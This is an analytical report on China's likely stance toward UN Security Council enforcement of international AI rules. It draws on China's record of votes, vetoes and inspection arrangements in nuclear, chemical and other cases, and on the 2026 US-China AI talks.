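China prefers the Assembly, but it might still accept enforcement by the Council. The Assembly commended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the Council later handled cases that arose under it. States could divide the work on AI in the same way, and Brazil's 2023 speech hinted at this. China has not proposed it. China has said who should discuss AI and who should help write the rules, but not what the Council should do when someone breaks them.

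China's choice of forum favours the development reading. Its own resolution and the Group of Friends are about training and access, and it has kept to those themes even when the Council was discussing loss of control. China also passed up several chances to ask for a stronger Council, but this is only slight evidence against the enforcement reading, because most other governments did the same.

China may also prefer the General Assembly because the Assembly cannot impose penalties on Chinese companies, and China would seldom need its veto if AI were handled there. This explanation is not easy to dismiss, but a government with that motive would have had little reason to bring new technologies to the Security Council in 2021, or to say four years later that the Council had a duty to assist. China could have questioned, as Russia did, whether the subject belonged in the Council at all.

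A draft resolution giving the Council a small but regular task would test China's position better than another speech. It might revive Yi Zeng's working group or require states to notify the Council of serious AI incidents. China already accepts direct talks with the United States about such incidents, so it could not easily call them purely domestic. If it still opposed a duty to notify the Council, even one without penalties, that would support the shield reading. Chinese support for a duty that also covered Chinese companies would be the first real evidence from AI itself for the enforcement reading.

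## How China has voted when violations reached the Council

No breach of an AI rule has come to a vote in the Council, so the best evidence of how China would vote is its record on nuclear and chemical weapons. In several of those cases, international inspectors found that a state had broken its obligations, and China had to decide whether to help punish it. Until 2017, China usually voted for sanctions after weakening them. Since then, only one draft resolution for new sanctions over weapons of mass destruction has come to a vote, and China vetoed it.

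### Votes on the IAEA's board

A nuclear violation normally reaches the Council through the IAEA's Board of Governors, where China has a vote but no veto. The table lists five of the Board's votes, with the numbers for, against and abstaining.

| Date | Accused state | Board's vote | China | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | North Korea | 28–2–4 | Against | Asked North Korea to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
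| February 2003 | North Korea | 31–0–2 | For | Met once, took no action |
| February 2006 | Iran | 27–3–5 | For | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| June 2011 | Syria | 17–6–11 | Against | Discussed the case in private, took no action |
| June 2025 | Iran | 19–3–11 | Against | Adopted no new measures |

In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste, and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, only China and Libya voted against reporting the case to the Security Council. In the Council, China abstained on resolution 825, which asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and admit the inspectors. The resolution passed by 13 votes to none.

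Ten years later North Korea had expelled the inspectors and again announced its withdrawal from the treaty. This time China voted to report it to the Council, while Russia abstained. But China then opposed even a critical Council statement, because it preferred talks, which it hosted in Beijing later that year.

China took longer to decide about Iran. It abstained in September 2005, when the Board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, and voted the following February to report Iran to the Council. By then the five permanent members had agreed that the Council would not act until March.

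In the Syrian case, Israel had bombed a building in the desert in 2007 that the IAEA thought was very likely a nuclear reactor. China and Russia voted against reporting Syria to the Council. In June 2025 only Russia and Burkina Faso joined China in opposing the finding against Iran. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the Council soon had to deal with the war as well.

China's vote on the IAEA Board does not reliably predict its vote in the Council. In 2003 China supported reporting North Korea to the Council, then resisted any action there. The Board's ability to outvote China, as it did in 1993, 2011 and 2025, matters more for an AI agency with similar rules. None of those three votes led the Council to adopt new sanctions, but China was not the only reason. In 1993 the United States chose to negotiate with North Korea, and in 2011 the Council was already divided over the uprising in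 Syria.

### North Korea: ten votes for sanctions, then a veto

North Korea is the fullest test of China's conduct, because China has been its treaty ally since 1961 and is by far its largest trading partner. Even so, China voted for ten sanctions resolutions against it between October 2006 and December 2017, all of which passed unanimously.

After North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, China used the negotiations over Resolution 1718 to narrow it before voting in favour. The United States wanted firm rules for inspecting cargo, but the resolution only called on states to inspect cargo as necessary and in line with their own laws. China also insisted that the measures rest on Article 41 of the Charter, which covers sanctions without force, so that nobody could cite the resolution to justify an attack. After the vote, China's ambassador said that his country still did not approve of the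 inspections.

Trade sanctions followed the same pattern. In March 2016 the Council banned North Korean exports of coal, the country's main source of foreign money, but exempted sales for "livelihood purposes", and China kept buying. The Council replaced the exemption with an annual limit that November and banned the coal trade completely in August 2017. A month later the United States proposed a full oil embargo and a freeze on the assets of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. The Council adopted neither measure but limited oil supplies, most of which came from China.

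China's bargaining weakened each round of sanctions but did not stop the sanctions from growing, and by the end of 2017 China had agreed to give up much of its own trade with North Korea. It had strong reasons to do so. North Korea was testing nuclear weapons close to the Chinese border, the United States was threatening war, and South Korea had accepted an American missile-defence system that China opposed.

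In December 2017 the Council also committed, in Resolution 2397, to restrict North Korea's oil supplies further if it launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in March 2022, and the United States proposed a draft resolution that would have cut the oil limits by a quarter. China and Russia vetoed it on 26 May 2022. The other 13 members voted in favour, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). China argued that more sanctions would hurt ordinary people without changing the government's behaviour, and that the United States had offered North Korea nothing in return for its earlier pause in testing.

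The dispute then spread to monitoring. Since 2009 a panel of experts had investigated how North Korea evaded the sanctions, including through coal deliveries in Chinese waters. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate and China abstained; SCProcedure gives the vote as 13 to 1. The sanctions stayed in force, but the UN no longer had independent experts to report on who was breaking them. Later that year the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team outside the UN.

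An AI sanctions regime would depend at least as heavily on such experts, because somebody would have to find out whether a blacklisted developer was still getting chips through front companies or renting computing power abroad. China gave up little by abstaining, since Russia's vote was enough to end the panel, but the abstention shows that China was not willing to defend independent monitoring against Russia.

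### Iran: from sanctions on a supplier to a veto

China also voted for four resolutions imposing sanctions on Iran, one of its largest oil suppliers. The first two, in December 2006 and March 2007, passed unanimously. The third passed in March 2008 by 14 votes to none, with Indonesia abstaining. The fourth passed in June 2010 by 12 votes to 2, with two elected members, Brazil and Turkey, voting against and Lebanon abstaining.

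China and Russia again limited the sanctions. The early resolutions allowed for the power reactor that Russia was building at Bushehr, and the 2010 resolution did not directly restrict Iran's oil and gas sales. China could therefore support the sanctions and keep the part of its relationship with Iran that it valued most. It might accept a similar bargain in an AI case, letting the Council ban sales of advanced chips to a partner country's laboratory while protecting that country's ordinary use of Chinese models and cloud services.

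By 2025 China's position had changed. The sanctions on Iran returned that September through a mechanism that did not require China's vote, after China and three other members tried and failed to extend sanctions relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. China has refused to accept that the sanctions are back. In June 2026 it tried to stop the Council from meeting about the committee that oversees them. The Council voted 11 to 2 to hold the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, and China could not veto the decision because it was procedural. The American delegate accused China and Russia of trying to "neutralize" the committee and complained that two members were blocking its regular report. Liberia proposed that UN staff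 report in the meantime.

On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution that would have extended the Iran expert panel for another year. Eleven members voted for it, and Somalia and Pakistan abstained (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). China went further than it had in the vote on North Korea's panel, when it only abstained.

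China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, defended the veto in the General Assembly two weeks later. According to China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026), Sun called the return of the sanctions "flawed both legally and procedurally" and traced the crisis to the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and to American attacks on Iran during negotiations. Sun also argued that the draft would obstruct diplomacy and, in the full Chinese text, said that attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards had made it hard for Iran to cooperate with inspectors. Sun wanted the United States to promise not to use force again, and Iran to continue peaceful nuclear work under strict IAEA supervision.

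Some of these reasons would not apply to an AI case. A new treaty might have no disputed sanctions to restore, and the state asking for penalties might not be at war with the accused. But China could use the argument about diplomacy in almost any case where talks were under way or possible. Sun's defence of Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy also resembles China's claim that every country has an equal right to develop AI.

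Within a few weeks in 2026, China let the Council condemn its partner Iran but blocked a text that it thought might lend legitimacy to military operations. The case concerned Iran's conduct in the Strait of Hormuz, not a breach of an arms treaty. On 11 March China abstained on a resolution that condemned Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours and called Iran's actions in the strait a threat to international peace. The resolution passed by 13 votes to none, according to The Journal's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026). On 7 April China vetoed a draft that "strongly encouraged" states to coordinate the defence of shipping there, in the wording of the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

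### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia brokered an agreement under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons. The Council adopted the plan unanimously in resolution 2118 that September. The resolution required Syria to destroy its stockpile under international inspection and stated that the Council would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply. China voted in favour and offered experts and money for the destruction.

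In 2015 China voted for an investigation into who was responsible for further chemical attacks in Syria. The joint investigators from the UN and the chemical weapons agency concluded in 2016 that government forces had used chlorine in three attacks and that the Islamic State had used mustard gas in another. France, the United Kingdom and the United States then proposed sanctions on 21 people and organisations, and a ban on selling helicopters to the government. China and Russia vetoed the draft on 28 February 2017. SCProcedure records nine votes in favour, three against (China, Russia and Bolivia) and three abstentions. China's ambassador said that the investigation was still under way and that sanctions would disturb peace talks.

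This case should worry anyone counting on China to support enforcement. China had accepted the rule, the inspections and the investigators, and had agreed in advance that a breach would have consequences, but it still blocked those consequences. The North Korean oil promise ended the same way five years later. In both cases China treated the promise as allowing the Council to consider sanctions without obliging China to vote for them.

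In October and November 2017, Russia set out to end the Syrian investigation. SCProcedure shows that Russia vetoed all three drafts that would have extended the investigators' mandate, while China abstained on each. The investigation ended, although China had put less effort into defeating the fact-finding than into defeating the penalties.

### Resolution 1540 and rules for non-state groups

China has been more willing to support the Council when it writes a general rule against terrorists and smugglers than when it punishes a state. The best example is resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in April 2004. It bound every UN member, including those that had not joined the relevant arms treaties.

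The resolution imposes three main duties:

- States must not help non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- They must pass and enforce laws that forbid such groups to make, acquire or use these weapons.
- They must guard dangerous materials and control their borders and exports.

A Council committee collects reports from governments and connects countries that need help to those that can give it. It cannot punish a country that does little.

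China won one important change before voting for resolution 1540. The draft referred to "interdicting" suspicious shipments, and the United States was then building a coalition to stop and search ships. China did not want the Council to endorse that effort, so it objected, and the sponsors removed the word. But China accepted the larger innovation of fifteen governments writing a law for all the others. Pakistan, India and several other states complained that the Council was acting as a legislature. China generally dislikes broad readings of the Charter, but it voted for one when the target was terrorists and the method was national law.

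China has continued to support resolution 1540 and has linked it to AI. At a Council briefing on the 1540 committee in March 2026, Fu Cong said AI, gene editing and synthetic biology could be misused for proliferation and called for global frameworks to govern them, as Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports. Of China's reported remarks on AI, this comes closest to linking it to a binding Council rule. But Fu did not ask the Council to extend the resolution to AI, and in the same speech he criticised the abuse of export controls.

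An AI version of resolution 1540 could require every state to criminalise the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction, protect the most dangerous models from theft, and check who is buying large amounts of computing power. China could support all of this without letting in foreign inspectors, since each government would carry out the rules itself. It would probably resist a clause on stopping chip shipments, for the same reason it objected to interdiction in 2004.

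Such a rule would do much less about companies. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A gang that steals a model fits this definition, but a licensed laboratory that exceeded a training limit with its government's approval probably would not. A dispute about that government's conduct would resemble the cases of North Korea and Iran.

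China has also protected individual militants. The Council keeps a list of people and groups linked to Al-Qaida and the Islamic State, and all states must freeze their assets. A committee decides who goes on the list by consensus, so any member can hold up a name without casting a public veto. For several years China held up the listing of Masood Azhar, who led an armed group based in Pakistan, one of China's closest partners. It dropped its objection in May 2019, after other members threatened to force an open vote. A criminal group with stolen chips would therefore be an easy case only if no government friendly to China was sheltering it.

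### Cases that touched China itself

The Council has never considered sanctions on the Chinese government, so three lesser cases have to stand in for that.

China held the Security Council's presidency in March 2020, when Covid-19 was spreading around the world from Wuhan, and scheduled no meeting about it. Zhang Jun, China's UN ambassador at the time, argued that the outbreak was a matter of public health and that the Council dealt with peace and security. The Council first discussed the pandemic on 9 April, at the request of elected members. It did not adopt a resolution on it until 1 July, when it unanimously passed resolution 2532. The text called for a pause in armed conflicts and did not discuss where the virus had come from.

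The United States was also responsible for part of the delay. It wanted the text to mention the virus's Chinese origin. China wanted a reference to the World Health Organization, and in May the United States blocked a compromise on that point. By contrast, in September 2014 China had voted for a resolution that declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. China's view of whether the Council should address a disease seems to have depended partly on where the disease began.

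If a dangerous model escaped from a Chinese laboratory, China could make the same argument, that the accident was a technical matter for specialists. It would struggle to keep the subject off the agenda for long, because nine votes would be enough for a meeting. But it could still keep any mention of fault out of a resolution and delay its adoption for months, and the Council might have far less time than that to respond to an AI incident.

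In the second case, by contrast, China let the Council punish Chinese companies. In March 2018 the committee that runs the North Korea sanctions blacklisted 21 companies for smuggling, including shipping firms from mainland China and Hong Kong. The committee works by consensus, so China could have stopped this. But the Chinese companies were obscure shipping firms that had broken sanctions China had voted for, and a leading AI developer would matter far more to the government.

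The third case is Taiwan. In January 1997 China vetoed a mission of military observers to Guatemala, and in February 1999 it vetoed an extension of the peacekeeping force in Macedonia. SCProcedure records no other negative vote on either draft. Neither country had broken a rule that the Council was trying to enforce, but both had diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory. China let the Guatemala mission go ahead ten days after the veto, once it had reached an understanding with the Guatemalan government. It gave a different reason for the Macedonia veto, but most observers connected that veto with Taiwan. China will thus cast the only negative vote when it considers its core interests at stake, though it has not done so since 1999.

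### China's doctrine on sanctions

Fu set out China's consistent public doctrine at a Council debate in August 2026. He asked members to be cautious with sanctions and force, to respect the sovereignty of the countries concerned, and to judge sanctions by whether they help a political settlement. He said sanctions that fail to achieve their purpose should be reviewed and obsolete ones ended promptly, according to Xinhua's *China calls for unity, cooperation among Security Council members* (2026). He also objected to putting drafts to a vote while members still disagree substantially, and urged all countries to carry out the Council's resolutions faithfully and oppose "illegal unilateral actions" that bypass the Council.

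Under this doctrine, sanctions are mainly a tool for getting governments to negotiate, and punishment for its own sake matters little. This explains much of China's voting. China supported pressure on Iran while talks with Iran were part of the plan, and opposed pressure on North Korea once it thought talks had failed because of the United States. The doctrine also suggests that, to win China's vote, a draft resolution on AI would need to make a specific demand, such as letting inspectors secure the model, and promise to lift the sanctions when the developer complied.

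But the doctrine is flexible enough to justify almost any vote. Nearly every set of sanctions has fallen short of its aims, so China can nearly always argue for a review. China's call for faithful implementation is also hard to reconcile with its refusal to recognise the Iran sanctions, which the UN Secretariat considers in force.

China's objection to unilateral sanctions reflects its interests as well as its legal views, because the targets are often Chinese. On 1 May 2026, the day the United States sanctioned a China-based oil terminal operator over trade with Iran, Fu called such measures against Chinese ships and companies "illegitimate" (United Nations, *Press Conference*, 2026). *China’s UN envoy blasts US ‘bullying’ as sanctions widen before Trump-Xi talks* (Magnier, 2026) describes the sanctions as the latest in a string of American moves to cut off Chinese money to Iran. At the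 same press conference, Fu listed decisions on South Sudan sanctions and the Libya arms embargo among the Council's ordinary work for the month, without objecting to either.

### China's use of the veto up to 2026

Sun told the General Assembly that China had always used the veto with "utmost caution", according to China Daily. The totals partly support this claim. SCProcedure counts 20 vetoes by the People's Republic between 1971, when it took over China's seat, and the end of 2025, far fewer than the United States or Russia cast. China cast two more in 2026, over the Strait of Hormuz and the Iran panel. Security Council Report notes that China often abstains when Russia vetoes alone, including on draft resolutions about Syria, Yemen and Mali.

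China has become much more willing to use its veto. It cast four vetoes before 2007 and has cast 18 since then, all 18 together with Russia. Ten of these concerned Syria. Only three of the 18 dealt directly with penalties or monitoring for weapons of mass destruction: the 2017 draft on Syria, the 2022 draft on North Korea and the 2026 draft on Iran.

Other governments can do little to make China regret a veto. By August 2026, the General Assembly had held 14 debates on vetoes under its 2022 rule, and none had produced a resolution, according to United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, figures since updated).

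### The votes by target

The table sorts the main cases by who stood to suffer from Council action. Russia's position is included because it turns out to matter.

| Target | Case | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state group | Resolution 1540, 2004 | For | For |
| Non-state group | Listing of Masood Azhar | Held up for years, accepted in 2019 | Did not block |
| Isolated state | North Korea, 2006–2017 | For, ten times | For, ten times |
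| Isolated state | North Korea, 2022 | Veto | Veto |
| Isolated state | North Korea panel, 2024 | Abstained | Veto |
| Partner | Iran, 2006–2010 | For, four times | For, four times |
| Partner | Iran panel, 2026 | Veto | Veto |
| Partner | Syria, 2013 | For | For |
| Partner | Syria, 2017 | Veto | Veto |
| China itself | Chinese smuggling firms, 2018 | Accepted | Accepted |
| China itself | Covid-19, 2020 | Resisted discussion, then for | For |

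The categories are rough. North Korea is China's ally, and it counts as isolated only because almost no government defended it during its nuclear tests. Syria mattered much more to Russia than to China.

The timing of the votes and Russia's position explain China's record on Iran, North Korea and Syria better than the identity of the target does. In the earlier years, China voted for sanctions on Iran four times and on North Korea ten times, and it voted to threaten Syria with sanctions, so it was not simply protecting its friends. It later vetoed measures against all three. In these cases, China never voted for a measure that Russia vetoed or vetoed one that Russia supported.

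That does not prove that China follows Russia, since the two governments may dislike the same drafts, and China's abstentions show that it does not always want to share the blame. Still, a sponsor who wants China's vote for AI sanctions should probably win over Russia too. Russia has said that each state should decide on its own controls over AI, so it is unlikely to support sanctions unless it also fears the violator.

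China's votes may also have depended on how clear the violation was. North Korea announced its nuclear tests, and earthquake stations around the world detected them, so nobody could deny them. The Syrian draft rested on investigators' conclusions, which China called premature. An illegal AI training run would be more like the Syrian case, because it would produce no seismic signal and the evidence might consist of chip records, electricity use and a former employee's testimony. China could more easily say that the facts were uncertain, unless its own experts had helped to establish them.

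Across all the cases, China was most willing to agree when the text excluded the use of force and spared the trade that mattered to China. An order to stop supplying one developer with chips could meet both conditions, though a general ban on technology exports to the developer's country probably could not.

### How far the pattern carries over to AI

The voting record is limited evidence. The sanctions votes on weapons concern only three states, and the ten North Korea resolutions were steps in one long negotiation, so they are not independent of one another. The table also omits drafts that Council members never put to a vote because they expected China to block them, which makes China look more cooperative than it was.

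It is also unclear whether the change in China's voting after 2017 is permanent. Relations between China and the United States deteriorated through the trade war, the pandemic and the chip controls, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended most Russian cooperation with the West. If these quarrels caused the change, better relations might bring back the bargaining of 2006 to 2017. But if China has concluded that sanctions do not work, or that its growing power lets it refuse them, the earlier votes are a poor guide to future ones. The vetoes of 2022 and 2026 fit both explanations, but they deserve more weight than the earlier votes in a forecast of the next few years.

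The most serious difference is that nuclear rules favour China, as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. When China voted to punish North Korea or Iran, it was protecting its own privilege as well as upholding a rule, and it had no reason to fear that the rule would be applied to its own weapons. A uniform limit on AI training would bind Chinese companies from the start, and every Council decision against a foreign developer would set a precedent that other governments could cite against a Chinese one.

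A vote in April 2024 gives some idea of how permanent members behave when a rule affects their own technology. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution reaffirming that no state may place nuclear weapons in orbit, while American officials were accusing Russia of developing such a weapon. The draft contained no sanctions and repeated a ban from a treaty that Russia had already joined. Russia vetoed it, China abstained and the other 13 members voted in favour, according to SCProcedure.

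AI rules might also end up favouring China. If a treaty let China and the United States keep the most powerful AI systems, under supervision, and barred other countries from building them, China would again have a privilege to protect. It might vote against a violator as readily as it once voted against North Korea. But such a treaty would contradict China's demand for equal rights to develop AI, and the developing countries whose support China has sought would be the first to object.

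## Would China accept binding AI limits and inspection at home?

China would have to join a treaty that caps AI training, and let an agency check compliance, before a Chinese company's violation could come before the Security Council. The agency would have little to report if it could not enter Chinese data centres.

Checking a cap would probably require three kinds of access. The government would declare its large data centres and the advanced chips in each. Inspectors would visit those sites, count the chips and compare the records of training runs with the declaration. If they suspected a hidden site, they would need access to it at short notice. China has accepted declarations and routine visits under other agreements, but its record on unwelcome searches is much weaker.

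### Chemical plants and nuclear sites

China has accepted more inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention than under any other arms treaty. It has been a member since the treaty took effect in 1997 and has declared former weapons plants and a very large civilian chemical industry. Inspectors have visited Chinese sites hundreds of times. The rules are the same for every member, and China benefits from them. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members and obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army left in China in 1945. This record counts against a simple form of the shield reading, which holds that China wants only rules that constrain others.

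The Convention also allows "challenge inspections", in which any member can send inspectors to any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may cover equipment to protect unrelated secrets. Only a three-quarters majority of the treaty's 41-member executive body can stop an inspection. China agreed to this, but declared on signing that members must not abuse the procedure to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how China would react to one.

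A 1993 incident helps explain China's wariness. The United States claimed a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, China let Saudi officials, with American technical advisers, search the cargo in a Saudi port. They found no such chemicals, and the United States refused to apologise. Evidence of a hidden Chinese data centre might well come from American intelligence too, and China could cite the *Yinhe* as a reason to doubt it.

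China accepts only limited inspection of its nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require it to accept any, because it is a recognised nuclear power. Under a voluntary agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1989, China lists civilian sites, the agency chooses a few to inspect, and China may remove sites from the list. In 2002 China became the first of the five nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force. In states without nuclear weapons, such a protocol helps inspectors look for undeclared activity. China's version mainly requires it to report its nuclear dealings with those states. For years after 2017, China also filed none of the annual reports on civilian plutonium that it and eight other countries had agreed to publish.

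If an AI treaty copied the nuclear model, the leading AI powers would have a special status, and China could choose which data centres inspectors saw. The inspection agency would then find little in China to refer to the Security Council. The chemical model would be much stronger, but China accepted it for weapons it had already given up, whereas it wants to lead the world in AI.

### The test ban

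China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and had announced a halt to its nuclear tests that summer. It hosts some of the treaty's monitoring stations but has not ratified it. Chinese officials say the legislature is still considering the treaty. Most observers think China is waiting for the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty cannot take effect until both countries ratify it.

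China's position in the negotiations is better evidence of its attitude to inspection than its failure to ratify. It wanted each on-site inspection to need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive body, or 34 votes. The United States wanted a lower threshold, and they settled on 30. China also tried, unsuccessfully, to stop states from using spy satellites to justify an inspection request. When it signed the treaty, it declared that it opposed the use of espionage in the name of verification.

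The same dispute would probably arise over an AI treaty, because someone would have to decide when a suspicion justified a search. A high threshold could protect a Chinese developer from inspection before the case reached the Security Council.

### A ruling and an investigation that China rejected

China and the Philippines have both joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 2006 China used its right under the treaty to exclude disputes over sea boundaries, historic titles and military activities from compulsory settlement. When the Philippines took China to arbitration under the treaty in 2013, China argued that the case was really about sovereignty and boundaries, and refused to take part. The tribunal found it could hear most of the claims. In July 2016 it ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China called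 the award null and void and has not complied.

China had accepted the treaty but denied that the tribunal had authority over this dispute. It could do the same under an AI treaty with an exception for national security, by claiming that a suspect data centre belonged to the army. That treaty's drafters would have to decide who judged that claim.

In early 2021 an international team visited Wuhan to study the origins of Covid-19 with Chinese scientists. Team members said China gave them summaries of early cases but withheld the raw patient data. That July the head of the World Health Organization proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in the Wuhan area. Within a week Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, rejected the plan as arrogant towards science. China argued that the joint study had already found a laboratory leak extremely unlikely, and that the next phase should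 look at other countries. In June 2025 the organization's expert group reported that China had still not supplied the requested early virus sequences and laboratory information.

This is the most worrying precedent for AI. The suspected source was an advanced laboratory, the facts were unclear, and the answer could have badly damaged the government. An accident with a Chinese AI model might have all three features. However, no treaty obliged China to accept laboratory audits, so it broke no promise by refusing. A treaty would at least make refusal a violation that an agency could report.

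### Two cases in which China gave way

China has accepted outside judgement when refusing would have cost it a lot of money. When it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it accepted compulsory rulings. After losing a case over its export limits on rare earths, metals used in electronics, it abolished the quotas in January 2015. Critics say that China often pursues the same aim by other means after losing, but it has changed its rules in response to many rulings.

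In the other case, China had for years refused to let American regulators see the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. Under a 2020 US law, those companies faced expulsion from American exchanges. In August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement, and American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the files. In December they reported complete access for the first time. Audit files are less sensitive than the code of an advanced model, but the case shows that China does not always hold to a refusal based on secrecy.

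The United States could in principle make a similar bargain over chips, offering access in return for inspection, but its leverage may be shrinking. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The US Commerce Department had tightened chip controls that same week, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

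### What Chinese officials say about binding limits

China's government already puts binding rules on AI companies. Since 2023, companies that offer AI services to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if those services could influence opinion. These checks focus on content and do not cap training. The government clearly accepts close control of developers, but it exercises that control itself.

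Chinese officials came closest to endorsing an international ban on some kind of AI during talks on autonomous weapons, where China says it supports a treaty in principle. But in a 2022 paper, China defined the weapons to be banned as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, so the ban would barely constrain China.

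Officials have been vaguer about civilian AI. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. That September a Chinese standards committee published a revised safety framework that included a warning about AI escaping human control. But the framework is guidance, and the white paper of June 2026 does not define its "red line". No Chinese official appears to have endorsed a numerical cap on training or foreign inspection of a Chinese AI developer.

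### What Chinese scientists propose

Some of China's best-known AI scientists, speaking for themselves, have gone further. In July 2025 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other foreign scientists in a statement issued in Shanghai, asking governments to agree on verifiable red lines for AI. That October both men also signed an international call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it.

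In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Developers test their own models under the framework. An international inspector could use the same tests if governments agreed on them and let the inspector run them.

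These scientists do not speak for the state, but they are not dissidents. Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his work. Their statements are weak evidence that the government wants verified limits, but they show that a Chinese scientist can publicly support such limits and that the government would have domestic experts to call on if it wanted them.

Other Chinese commentators are more suspicious of American motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, some of these commentators and state media said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more American controls on Chinese AI. A government that shared this view would be wary of any cap Washington proposed.

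### The talks with Washington in 2026

The two governments discussed AI at three summits in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, specialists interviewed for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw uncertain promise in the channels for dialogue announced there. A commentary published by Fudan University was more hopeful. It said the meeting had helped give AI a more pragmatic place in the two countries' strategic dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

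The clearest results came from Xi's visit to Washington in September. Economic officials had met in New York beforehand and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments then agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

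Some observers compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", although Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Just before the White House released its text, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The text did little to change that, since it set no limit on AI and included no right to check anything.

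Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails". The official accounts of the two meetings differ on several points.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
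| Next round of the dialogue (September) | By November | In November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Guardrails (November) | Agreed that some were needed | Not mentioned |
| Military AI (November) | Agreed that humans must always be involved | Not mentioned. Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts from September. They are almost identical apart from the name and the date of the next round, so officials had probably negotiated them together. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, added afterwards that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

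The November differences matter more. The American account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it in a television interview the next day. Even his wording varied, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". The second would allow AI to make smaller decisions alone. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure human control of AI. It does not call this an agreement or report whether the round of talks due that month took place. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

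In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The 2026 understanding would cover far more, but China has not confirmed it in writing. Neither agreement includes a way to verify compliance.

### Limits through Washington or through the UN

China may be keeping serious limits for direct dealings with Washington, while using the UN to promote development and its own standing. That would fit its record of sponsoring General Assembly texts on training and access but agreeing on an incident channel with the United States. China would have reason to prefer this approach, because the two countries could agree on a cap covering most of the leading developers without persuading 191 other governments. China would also avoid inspectors answerable to an international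 majority. If either side cheated, the other could stop complying or retaliate, and the Security Council would have no role.

The bilateral talks have not produced serious limits either, which counts against this interpretation. They are also easy to break off. In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, at a meeting that also covered AI safety.

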